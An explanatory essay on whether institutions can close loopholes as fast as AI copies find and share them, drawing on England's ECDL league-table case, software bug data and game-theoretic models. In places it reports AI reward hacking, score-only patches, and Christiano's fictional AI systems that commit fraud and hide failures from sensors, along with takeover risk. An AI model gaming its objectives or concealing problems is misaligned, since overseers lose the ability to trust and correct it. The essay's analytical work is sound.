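# Can human institutions close loopholes as fast as AI systems deployed at scale find and spread them?

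## The question and where it comes from

Rules, performance measures and computer programs all permit some things their makers did not intend. Institutions usually close these loopholes after somebody notices an abuse, and the fix takes effect only once the responsible body has agreed on it. Until recently, people did nearly all the searching for loopholes, and they were limited by how fast they could read, experiment and talk to one another. AI systems now search too. A provider can run millions of copies of one model at once, and what one copy finds can reach the rest. Writers on AI safety, computer security and law disagree about whether institutions can close loopholes as fast as these systems can find and spread them.

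### A computing certificate in English schools

England's Department for Education publishes league tables of secondary schools, in which the main score is Progress 8. Ofsted's *Vocational qualifications, Progress 8 and 'gaming'* (2018), a post by the schools inspectorate, explains the calculation. A pupil's total counts English and mathematics twice, then adds three more academic subjects and three further qualifications from an approved list. The department compares that total with those of pupils who had the same results at the end of primary school. The approved list used to include the European Computer Driving Licence (ECDL), a certificate in word processing, spreadsheets and presentations. It counted as much as a GCSE, the exam that pupils normally take at 16 after a two-year course.

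In 2015 the PiXL Club, a network that schools pay to join for help with raising results, emailed its 1,300 members recommending the ECDL as an "insurance policy" for pupils at risk of missing five good GCSE passes, an older league-table measure. The email mentioned schools that planned to teach it in three days (Phillips, *Schools urged to enter pupils for fast-track 'GCSE'*). Pupils earned 26,250 of the certificates in the year to June 2015 and 117,200 the following year (Staufenberg, *Fast-track ECDL IT qualification pass rate soars by 350%*). At one school, 196 of 228 pupils took both the ECDL and the GCSE in the same subject. All of them passed the ECDL and 40% passed the GCSE. By 2017 there were 150,000 entries, equal to more than a quarter of all pupils taking GCSEs (FFT Education Datalab, *Some MATs look to have been hit hard*, 2018).

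The department then removed the certificate from the 2018 tables. According to FFT Education Datalab's *The impact of changes to Progress 8 in 2018* (2018), the average score fell from +0.20 to −0.04 at schools that had entered over 90% of their pupils for it, and rose from +0.04 to +0.14 at schools that had hardly used it.

Progress 8 is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, which here is good teaching. The ECDL's inclusion on the list was a *gap*, a place where a rule, metric or program permits something its makers did not intend. Entering whole year groups after a three-day course was an *exploit*, a working way of using a gap. *Discovery time* runs from the start of a search to the first working exploit. The *exposure window* is the time when someone knows an exploit and the fix is not yet in force. Nobody recorded the discovery time for the ECDL, but the exposure window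 included at least the exam results of 2015, 2016 and 2017.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier applies the same terms to tax in *The Coming AI Hackers*, where loopholes are vulnerabilities and avoidance strategies are exploits. In AI, the corresponding behaviour is *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well by a route its designers did not intend. Schneier's *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to learn not to bump into things but learned to drive backwards, because it had no bump sensors at the rear.

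An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model. Many instances searching together shorten the discovery time by an amount a simple calculation can estimate, and in 2026 one OpenAI agent's discovery reached others. Faster discovery opens more exposure windows at once without lengthening any of them, and fast sharing lets more users exploit each gap before it is fixed. PiXL had to rely on emails and conferences to spread the ECDL, and even so it took only two or three years.

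### Five steps of repair

The *patch cycle* is the series of steps from the first abuse of a loophole to an enforced fix. People must notice the abuse, agree on a fix, write it, roll it out and enforce it. Much of this work falls to the *rule-setter*, whoever writes and revises the rule or metric, such as a regulator, an online platform, a software vendor or an AI laboratory.

Outsiders such as journalists, researchers, customers or rivals are usually the ones who notice when a loophole is being exploited, and this takes time because one odd case proves little. The trade newspaper Schools Week reported the PiXL email in 2015. The inspectorate's education director, Sean Harford, took the matter up in spring 2016 after reading a head teacher's blog, according to Tes' *Ofsted to penalise schools for 'gaming' league tables* (2016). By then, Education Datalab had found that pupils averaged the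 equivalent of an A in the ECDL and less than a C across their GCSEs, as Phillips reported in *ECDL lifts GCSE grades, but Ofqual uneasy*.

Then people must agree that the conduct is an abuse and on who is responsible for stopping it. PiXL's chair denied any abuse: "This is not gaming. It is good teaching." Responsibility was split between three bodies. Dickens reports in *The game changer* that Ofqual, the exams regulator, said it regulates qualifications but does not choose which ones count in the tables. The department chooses them, and the inspectorate judges how schools behave. Where the rule is a statute, this step also includes public consultation and votes.

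Writing the fix can be the easy part. For the ECDL, it meant leaving one line out of a list, though only after Ofqual had demanded evidence of teaching hours and the department had carried out a review. A software vendor's engineers have to find the faulty code, change it and test that the change breaks nothing else. Legislative drafters have a harder task because they must close a loophole without outlawing similar but honest conduct, and they can't test a draft the way engineers test code.

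Fixing a loophole hurts people who relied on the old rule. In February 2017 the department announced that the ECDL would leave the league tables in 2019, which gave schools time to plan. A month later it brought the date forward to 2018. Dickens reported in *ECDL dropped from 2018 league tables* that the head teachers' union objected to changing the rules partway through two-year courses, and that the institute that runs the certificate warned that schools faced "difficult decisions" about pupils who had already started.

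Enforcement took little work here, since the department calculates the tables itself. A tax authority has to audit returns and then defend its decisions on appeal. Sometimes enforcement comes too late to matter. Since October 2018, American rules have ranked candidates for donor hearts by objective signs of urgency, and hospitals can ask for exceptions. The designers of the rules wanted fewer exceptions, but *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that exceptions rose to some 30–40% of listings, that regional boards approve over 95% of requests, and that many patients receive a heart before any board reviews the request. Patients with exceptions die less often while waiting than patients who meet the standard criteria, which suggests that some are less ill than their rank implies.

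An enforced fix can also send people looking for another loophole. After the ECDL was removed from school league tables, registrations for another IT certificate that counted in the same way rose from 7,769 to more than 14,000 within a year, according to Schools Week's *Schools turn to new IT course in droves after ECDL scrapped*. The certificate's exam body had to turn schools away, the article reported, but insisted its course was not an easy option.

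### Christiano's two stories

An influential argument that this cycle could fail against AI comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) begins with the difference between goals that people can measure quickly and goals they cannot. A police force can count reported crimes much more easily than it can tell how much crime it prevents. Machine learning works largely by trying many things and doing more of what scores well, so it strengthens the pursuit of whatever can be scored. The essay predicts that people will build proxies for what they care about, and that the proxies will stop tracking the real aim as they are pursued harder. Police forces, for example, will reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies will raise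 profits by manipulating their customers.

In Christiano's account, patching works for a while. People recognise failures, improve the proxies and add ad hoc restrictions. But as the whole system grows more complex, repairs become too hard for human reasoning alone and need their own trial and error, so the people making them also end up optimising for something easy to measure. Eventually large repairs meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the essay's second half, on AI systems that seek influence, Christiano adds that a society that is good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm it into doing more.

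Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is a fictional story mostly about repairing AI failures. "Outer" alignment is the problem of giving an AI system the right objective, as distinct from getting the trained system to pursue it ("inner" alignment). In the story, an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that all appears well. Each failure gets a sensible fix. Trainers penalise the adviser when a fraud comes to light later, score the factory on corrected audits, and check the city by satellite. They then add auditors for the auditors and hundreds of extra cameras.

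The fixes work on every kind of failure that people have seen. Meanwhile, the factories, treaties and security systems grow too complicated for anyone to follow, and people judge them by measured results alone. Eventually the systems for detecting problems fail in a way that no report shows. People could have improved the sensors only by anticipating the problem, but by then they think far too slowly to keep up with the automated world. An equally serious problem is that they can no longer tell a real warning from a false one, and acting on warnings faster would not fix that.

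Christiano did not offer this as a forecast. The story assumes that alignment is harder and society handles AI more competently than he expected, and that inner alignment is a surprisingly small problem. He placed it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He was sceptical that a real society would be so competent and united, and thought an earlier, messier collapse was also likely, with AI systems openly committing fraud and theft. The pace, about three years from a slightly strange world to an unrecognisable one, also felt a bit fast to him, and he thought AI systems might help solve the problem if there were more time. His median expectation in 2019 was that people would manage alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. The stories therefore describe how competent patching could fail, but are little evidence of how probable that is.

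He has since become more worried about the near term. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that governance was probably not mature enough to notice things going wrong and respond. In his summary of the conversation, Patel still allowed that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture from the same month in which Christiano said that an AI system resisting a government could create confusion about who was causing the trouble. That would disrupt the first two steps of the cycle, which come before writing a fix.

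### Three answers

Those who expect patching to fall behind point first to the limited capacity of existing institutions. Schneier wrote in 2021 that the American tax authority could not deal with dozens of newly discovered loopholes, let alone thousands, because the systems for handling them developed around human hackers. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) borrows the software term "zero-day", a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists. It argues that software vendors can ship a patch quickly, whereas closing a legal gap often requires lengthy legislation, and that an AI system could collect such gaps and hold them until they would do the most damage. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that legislators did not design existing laws for the small decisions of billions of AI agents. Some pessimists extend the argument to software. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that if the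 best AI stays expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford it across everything they own, while an attacker can concentrate on one part.

The opposing view is that defenders have AI too. Schneier agrees about the long run, because the tool that finds a loophole in a tax code can also find it in the draft, and the drafters can close it before the law takes effect. The danger is greatest during the transition, while old rules written without such help are still in force. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* suggests that organisations may come to patch the products they buy without waiting for the vendor, though it calls its predictions speculation and raises questions of correctness and liability. Defenders of AI systems also have the *central update*, a change by a model's provider that reaches every instance it serves. A provider that finds its model using an exploit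 can retrain or restrict that one model, whereas the inspectorate had to worry about 2,240 schools that used the ECDL to some extent, each with its own head teacher.

How reassuring this is depends on how good AI-written fixes are. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found that patches written by models often fixed the reported score without fixing the underlying mechanism. The same weakness is central to Christiano's stories.

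Other arguments make speed secondary. On this view, gaps stay open because people benefit from them, cannot agree, or face pressures that would produce the next exploit anyway. FFT Education Datalab concluded from the ECDL that these pressures deserve more attention than the single qualification, because once some schools gain on a measure where one school's rise is another's fall, others will follow. Schneier warns of hacks so entrenched that politics prevents a patch. Christiano made an extreme version of the point on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that after people have handed most work to AI systems, they will eventually be unable to reverse the change, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world" will not want it reversed, and most of that "everyone" will be AI.

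The ECDL timetable gives this last view some support. Two years passed between the first press report and the decision to act, although the abuse was public throughout. Once the department wanted to move faster, it took a year off the roll-out within about a month. Faster analysis would have done little to shorten the delay. But the exploit was also simple and easy to see in exam statistics, and only one qualification needed removing. A department with a thousand such cases might have fallen behind even if it wanted to act quickly.

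### How the evidence differs

Software provides the best measurements. Vendors date their patches, public databases number the flaws, and security firms record when they first see an attack, so researchers can count the days between these events. Even these records leave out the flaws that nobody has caught an attacker using.

Law and metrics have nothing comparable. People who find a profitable loophole seldom disclose when they found it, and *Legal Zero-Days* points out that legal systems have no automated testing and often involve overlapping jurisdictions that maintain their rules unevenly. Data can be missing even for schools, which are among the most heavily measured institutions anywhere. When Schools Week tried to check the grades for the certificate that replaced the ECDL, the regulator and two exam bodies each said they held no results. Effects are also hard to isolate. Three groups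 of schools with many ECDL entries lost between 0.38 and 0.48 points in 2018, and FFT Education Datalab thought the certificate's removal accounted for perhaps half of that.

Mathematical models can show under which assumptions institutions fix loopholes too slowly to keep up, but only observation can show whether those assumptions hold. Controlled experiments let researchers count exactly how many loopholes are found, but only where someone has already written the rules, the goal and the feedback in a form a computer can use. Schneier regards the ambiguity of most real rules as a near-term defence because it makes them hard to put in that form, so success rates in these experiments may be higher than in practice. Incidents with deployed agents provide real-world evidence, but there are few of them, and outsiders often depend on the company involved for the details. Market regulators, search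 engines and auditors have records that go back much further, but most of these records describe gaming by people or by programs that people wrote for the purpose.

Repair times in software are probably closer to the fastest that institutions can manage than to what is typical, so they need care when used as a guide to other institutions. A vendor can write a fix without a vote, and a computer applies the new code exactly as written. A ministry or a parliament has to do more at nearly every step.

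## A simple calculation of search, spread and repair

Suppose one instance of a model searches continuously and finds a particular gap at a constant rate r. It takes 1/r on average to find the gap, and the chance that it hasn't found it after time t is e^(−rt). If N instances search independently, the chance that none has found it by then is e^(−rt) to the power N, or e^(−Nrt). This is the same as for one instance with a rate of Nr, so the first find takes 1/(Nr) on average. If one instance would take an average of 1,000 years, a million instances would take a thousandth of a year, or about 8.8 hours.

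A constant rate means that a searcher who has failed for a year is no closer to success than one who has just begun. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this on more than 31,000 security reports about Firefox and Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome browser. They measured the time between the first report of a flaw and a second report by someone else. Second reports clustered in the first few days, and after that the chance of one stayed low and fairly even for a long time. They concluded that the pool of easy flaws is limited and that other flaws may stay hidden for long. A constant rate fits the hidden flaws better than the easy ones.

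The formula also assumes that a searcher knows at once when it has succeeded. If each test takes time c to return a result, the first confirmed find takes at least c, however many copies are searching. A million copies could draft a million tax schemes in an afternoon, but if the tax office takes two years to challenge a return, nobody knows for two years which schemes work. Software is much quicker to test. Tools called sanitizers flag memory misuse as soon as it happens in a running program, so an AI system can try an attack and see the result almost immediately. Logic errors, such as letting the wrong user approve a payment, often give no such signal, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that this makes them harder to search for automatically.

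### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Mathematics also allows fast checking, because a program called Lean can verify a proof written in its own language. In September 2026, OpenAI ran a very large parallel search on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents had proved that this breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Translating the proof into Lean's language and checking it took another 17 hours.

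If all 10,000 agents had worked throughout, they would have spent about 100 years of agent time in under four days. But the formula assumes that agents search independently, and these did not. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to disprove it, and encouraged them to try different approaches. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the company moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Later it collected the most useful insights from each group and passed them to the others. A coordinated team like this is probably faster than 10,000 isolated copies, so the run is a poor test of the 1/(Nr) rule.

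OpenAI also had a reason to expect success, because it began its search after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of the search in the "millions of dollars", and few loopholes are worth that much to one user.

### Copies that search alike

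Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and the same blind spots, so N in the formula should be the *effective number of searchers*, which is the number of independent searchers the copies are equivalent to. If a million copies are equivalent to 1,000 independent searchers, the first discovery takes a year instead of 8.8 hours.

A standard statistical formula gives the effective number of independent copies as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the actual number of copies and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.001 reduces a million copies to about 1,000. Statisticians designed the formula for averaging estimates, so it is only a rough guide to searching. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives a more exact limit for tasks where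 one success is enough. Adding copies keeps helping, but only on problems that a single copy has some chance of solving.

They also measured the effect, using 13 small models in teams of up to 30 copies. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time on average. If 30 independent searchers each had that chance on every problem, at least one would almost always be right. But at least one of the 30 copies was right on only 54.4% of the problems, roughly what two independent searchers would have managed. Even that gain depended on somebody recognising the right answer, and nearly all of it disappeared when the copies voted instead.

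The experiment probably made the copies more alike than searching agents would be, since most of the models had to answer before reasoning and the researchers allowed little randomness. Agents that run code for hours can diverge more. The Chrome team runs its bug-finding models over the same code several times because the results vary, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Mixing different models also adds variety, but perhaps less than the number of models suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied AI judges rather than searchers, 16 judges from five model families provided about as much evidence as 4.7 independent ones.

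### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Software records also indicate how much searches overlap. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a private collection of zero-days. According to the summary in *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), an average of 5.76% became public within a year because someone else discovered them, and under 1% did within 90 days. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that 40% became public over the whole life of the collection.

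Herr and his co-authors measured overlap differently, by counting flaws that were reported a second time before they became public. This happened with 12.7% of more than 2,600 flaws, most of them serious. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Atefi and colleagues, with far more data on the two browsers, later found rates of 8.6% for Chromium and 9.3% for Firefox in released versions. These counts leave out anyone who finds a flaw without reporting it.

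These figures now look out of date. In April 2026 Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, as saying that duplicate reports had begun to arrive daily, "something that never happened before". In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Samba developer Bagnall (2026) estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in that file-sharing software are reported more than once. Two people who spent five months building an AI bug hunter reported 126 findings, 35 of them duplicates, according to PentesterLab (2026). But another contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) had sent about a dozen reports to one major project without hearing of any duplicates.

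More searchers would overlap more even if they worked independently, so the new counts do not give the effective number. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, does blame shared tools for the overlap. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes him on "different people finding the same things with the same tools". Overlap helps defenders in one way, because a flaw their own scan finds is more likely to be one an attacker would have found.

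### Spread before the fix

Suppose the rule-setter needs 90 days from the first find to enforce a fix. Each copy has about a 0.025% chance of finding the gap on its own in that time, so without sharing, about 246 of the million copies find it. On average they find it halfway through, which gives them about 11,000 copy-days of use in total. With instant sharing, all million copies can use it for the full 90 days, or 90 million copy-days. Sharing therefore makes the possible abuse about 8,000 times as great, even though the fix takes equally long.

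Similar copies can produce some of this effect without communicating. If the million copies fall into 1,000 groups whose members search identically, the first find takes a year, but 1,000 copies then have the exploit at the same moment. Something like this seems to be happening with software flaws. The Linux kernel documentation now tells people to treat bugs they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day".

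### When repairs fall behind

Repair works like a queue. If searchers report 50 new gaps a week and the rule-setter can fix 40, the backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches 520 after a year. A gap reported at that point waits 13 weeks for repair. Once a backlog has formed, faster discovery lengthens every exposure window. Duplicate reports add to the wait, because somebody has to read each one to identify it.

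By 22 May 2026 the AI company Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, according to figures from its dashboard quoted by the security vendor Penligent. Some projects may have needed more time, but Anthropic also described human triage and review as the rate-limiting step. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, expects such delays to last even if AI writes good patches, because much of the work lies in checking that a change breaks nothing, carrying it over to older versions and getting customers to upgrade. Teams also start with the repairs that take the least work, so the remaining flaws tend to be deep design faults, which are often valuable to attackers. Sistany concedes that no published breakdown of costs settles which step is the slowest.

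A rich vendor can quickly increase its capacity for repair. Google has AI agents draft fixes, criticise them and write tests before a developer reviews the result. Two Chrome releases in 2026 contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 releases combined.

Fixes can also open new gaps. If each fix opens an average of p new gaps, G original gaps lead to pG more, those lead to p²G, and so on. When p is below 1, the total number of fixes is G/(1 − p). For 1,000 gaps, that is 1,250 fixes if p is 0.2 and 10,000 if p is 0.9. Even at 0.2, a team that makes 40 fixes a week reduces the number of gaps by only 32. When p is 1 or more, the work never ends. The removal of the ECDL, which sent schools to another IT certificate, looks like a case of p near 1, although that certificate was already available.

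One good repair can also close many gaps. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* reports that Mozilla's AI system repeatedly tried to break out of Firefox's protective sandbox by a route outside researchers had used in earlier years, and that a single change to the browser's architecture blocked every attempt. Prossimo, a project that promotes safer programming languages, expects some software projects to be overwhelmed if they fix flaws one by one.

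### Few gaps or many

The search formula also applies to defenders. A million independent copies that search for 88 hours, ten times the average discovery time, will miss fewer than one in 20,000 of the gaps as hard to find as the one in the example. If a vendor does this before releasing a product and fixes everything it finds, attackers with the same model will have almost no gaps of that difficulty left to discover.

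That is realistic only if the gaps are few enough to fix. *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, from the security company HackerOne, says that removing one flaw out of 6 is a real improvement, while removing one out of 6,000 is "noise". Two equally thorough searches give a rough estimate of the total if the gaps found in the first are repaired before the second. If the first search finds 100 gaps and the second finds 60, the estimate is 250 at the start, because each search then found 40% of the gaps present (100 of 250, then 60 of the remaining 150). If the second finds 99, the estimate is 10,000. These estimates tend to be too low, because the first search finds the easier gaps and leaves harder ones for the second.

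Evidence from software is mixed on whether defenders can eventually find every flaw. Ozment and Schechter's study of the operating system OpenBSD, which *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) summarises, found that reports of flaws in the original code declined over seven and a half years. But new code kept adding flaws. In Firefox, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security bugs, and an early version of its stronger Claude Mythos Preview then found 271, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, says the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports. The jump from 22 to 271 suggests some caution, since a stronger model can find many bugs that an earlier one missed.

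*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) modelled this difference between searchers. A simple tool that feeds random variations of data into a program ran out of discoveries within months, while more creative searchers were still finding flaws after ten years. Chrome's developers add code faster than bulk scans can cover it, so they now scan each change as it comes in. Schneier agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly (Schneier on Security, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, 2026).

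### Motive, detection and deterrence

The calculation assumes that every copy will search for flaws and that somebody will use every known exploit. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) predicts that attackers will stop looking for flaws when they can earn more by using their computing time to mine bitcoin. Most flaws found with AI's help also seem to go unused. By mid-2026, attackers were known to have exploited 14 of 1,061, about the same rate as for other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

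The fixed 90-day window is unrealistic too, because heavy use attracts attention. A tax office might overlook 246 odd returns, but it would probably notice a million. Wide sharing could therefore shorten the time to a fix, so a careful attacker might keep an exploit private. A bank that signs its filings may also avoid a loophole that an anonymous attacker would use the same day, because the bank could lose its licence.

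## Mathematical models of rule-setters and gamers who update at different speeds

Formulas for search and repair estimate how long a gap stays open, but they leave out how each side reacts to the other. People change their behaviour when a rule changes, and a rule-setter who expects this can write a different rule from the start. Computer scientists have modelled this contest between a rule-setter and *gamers*, the people or programs that adjust their behaviour to get a better result, and some of the models let the two sides update at different speeds.

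### Publishing a rule that people will game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with school admissions. The number of books in a pupil's home predicts success at school quite well, but if a school selected pupils on that basis, parents could buy books and leave them unread. In the paper's model, a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. A "Contestant" sees the rule and can then change the application, at a cost that both players know. The Jury wants its decisions to fit applicants as they were before any changes. The Contestant wants to be accepted, and makes a change only if it costs less than acceptance is worth.

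Suppose a school wants pupils from homes with more than 100 books. A place is worth $2,000 to a family and a book costs $20, so a family will buy up to 99 books to get in. If the school asks for 101 books, almost any family can buy enough to qualify. If it asks for 200, only families that already own more than 100 will buy the rest. The school then admits exactly the pupils it wanted, but a family with 120 books has to buy 80 it has no use for.

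Raising the bar works here because the cost of a change is the price of the final state minus the value of what the family already had. For costs of this kind, Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule from examples. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They tested the approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it did better than a standard classifier even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was wrong and there was only a little gaming.

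In this model, the rule-setter accounts for gaming before it publishes a rule, so it never has to patch the rule later and neither side's speed matters. It does need a good estimate of how much money or effort gaming takes.

### Retraining after each response

Most rule-setters don't have such an estimate, so they publish a rule, watch what happens and revise it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this process. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that charges a borrower high interest because it predicts a default makes that default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction.

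Write θ for the rule, D(θ) for the data that people produce once the rule is in force, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the loss, or error, of the rule on one person's data Z. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the rule itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

*Repeated retraining* means choosing each new rule to minimise the loss on the data produced under the previous rule. A *stable point* is a rule that minimises the loss on the data produced under it, so retraining returns the same rule.

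Suppose an exam board wants its target mark to match what pupils achieve. It measures its error by the squared difference between marks and target, so each year it minimises the error on the latest results by setting the new target at the previous year's average. With a target of zero, pupils average 10. Each extra point on the target leads teachers to coach the average up by e points, so the average under a target θ is 10 + eθ. Starting from zero with e = 0.5, the yearly updates give targets of 10, 15 and 17.5, and eventually settle at 20. With e = 1.2, the targets go 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing, because each increase in the target raises the next average by 1.2 times as much.

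Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

The *sensitivity* ε is the most the data can shift when the rule moves by one unit. The *strong convexity* γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best rule, and the *smoothness* β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the rule or the data changes. For the squared loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. In the exam example ε equals e, so retraining settles when e is 0.5 but not when it is 1.2. They also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any of the three requirements is missing.

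Retraining may never settle if the response to a rule changes abruptly. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 when the rule is at least ½ and 1 when it is below ½. A rule-setter that keeps refitting the rule to the latest data alternates between 1 and 0 forever, even though a fixed rule of ½ would have a smaller error.

Retraining can also settle on a bad rule. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable points lie close to the best rule if the loss is strongly convex and does not change too steeply with the data, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where retraining converges to a stable point with the highest performative risk of any rule. A regulator in this situation would find every year that its rule was the best fit to the latest data, and would have no reason to change it.

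All of this assumes that people finish adapting before the next revision. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) notes that this holds only if the rule changes more slowly than society adapts, and gives road-congestion forecasts as a case where it may not. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the response depend on both the rule and the population's current state, so that some groups can adapt later than others. They found conditions under which retraining still converges.

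In the exam example, suppose coaching takes time, and the average moves only halfway each year towards the level that the target would eventually produce. With e = 0.5, the targets are 10, 12.5 and 14.4, and they continue to rise towards 20. With e = 1.2, they are 10, 16 and 22.6, compared with 10, 22 and 36.4 if coaching worked immediately. Slower adaptation gives the board more time, but in the second case the targets still rise without limit. If AI lets the teachers adapt at once, the board loses that extra time.

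### Who leads and who follows

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that whether the rule-setter or the gamers lead depends on how often each side updates. In a Stackelberg game, the leader moves first and the follower responds. Earlier work had assumed that the rule-setter leads.

Their example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for many months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past that particular filter, so the filter's owner leads and the spammers follow. If the owner instead retrains the filter every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, their clicks that week depend on how the retrained filter treats the new emails, and hardly at all on the filter they saw when they wrote them. The spammers now lead, and their best plan is to choose emails that get the filter retrained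 in their favour. Drivers for ride-sharing companies have done something similar by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logging back on.

Under the first main theorem, the contest converges to the rule-setter's equilibrium if the rule-setter updates more slowly than the gamers. This equilibrium is the best result the rule-setter can get as leader when the gamers respond optimally. If the rule-setter updates faster, the contest converges to the gamers' equilibrium, where they lead and the rule-setter responds. The faster party is therefore the follower and does not automatically win.

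In the second theorem, the rule-setter uses logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, and the gamers want the highest predicted score. Neither side does worse when the gamers lead than when the rule-setter leads, and in some cases both do better.

It is surprising that both sides can gain, but a simplified form of their linear example shows how. A lender predicts reliability from one feature, which it would give a weight of 1 if there were no gaming. Every applicant can inflate the feature by up to 2 units. If the lender leads, the applicants treat the weight as fixed and inflate by the full 2. The lender expects this and sets the weight at only 0.2, so each applicant gains 0.4 and the lender's average loss is 0.4. If the applicants lead, they know that the retrained rule will give the feature less weight the more they inflate it, so they do best by inflating it by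 1. The lender responds with a weight of 0.5, each applicant gains 0.5, and the lender's average loss falls to 0.25.

A real lender could subtract inflation that it knows everyone has added, but this one can't. The applicants also act as a single player. One spammer among thousands barely affects how a filter retrains, so it has no reason to hold back, and the benefit to both sides depends on gamers holding back together. The drivers did this by coordinating. Copies of one AI model might behave similarly enough to hold back together, but copies working for competing users would each have a reason to inflate as much as possible.

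The theorems assume a large difference in speed, gamers who learn to do as well in the long run as the best fixed strategy, and a rule-setter that can observe the gamers' pace and choose its own. In the simulations, the faster side made 100 or 200 updates for each one by the slower side. Zrnic and colleagues had in mind online platforms with plenty of data and computing power. A ministry that revises its rules once a year cannot choose to be faster than gamers who use AI every day, so it has to lead.

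Leading can still work, as it does for the school that asks for 200 books. But when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the follower never does worse than it would as leader, and often does better. A criminal attack on a bank is close to that kind of contest, so the attacker's speed is an advantage there.

### When a quick reaction backfires

Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, reached a less favourable result for fast rule-setters. They modelled many banks, each either moderate or strict, competing for the same loan applicants. Good applicants, who can repay, either apply as they are or pay to improve their application. Bad applicants can fake their details cheaply or improve honestly at a higher cost. Moderate banks can't detect faking. Strict banks can, but they also reject good applicants who haven't improved their applications.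 Among both banks and applicants, a strategy spreads if it earns more than average.

When 85% of applicants are good, either all the banks end up strict and the good applicants pay to satisfy them, or all the banks end up moderate and lend to fakers. The second outcome is worse for the banks. 30% of starting points led to it when the banks adapted at the same speed as applicants, and 52% did when the banks adapted five times as fast.

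The model's equations suggest why. At first, strict banks lose good customers who have not yet learned to improve their applications. Fast banks become moderate to win those customers. Once most banks are moderate, good applicants have no reason to improve, and any bank that turned strict would lose them. Slower banks would have given the applicants time to adapt. Couto and colleagues think their result may differ from that of Zrnic and colleagues because their model includes a whole population of competing rule-setters. The models also differ in that these banks copy strategies that are currently profitable and do not plan for how applicants will respond.

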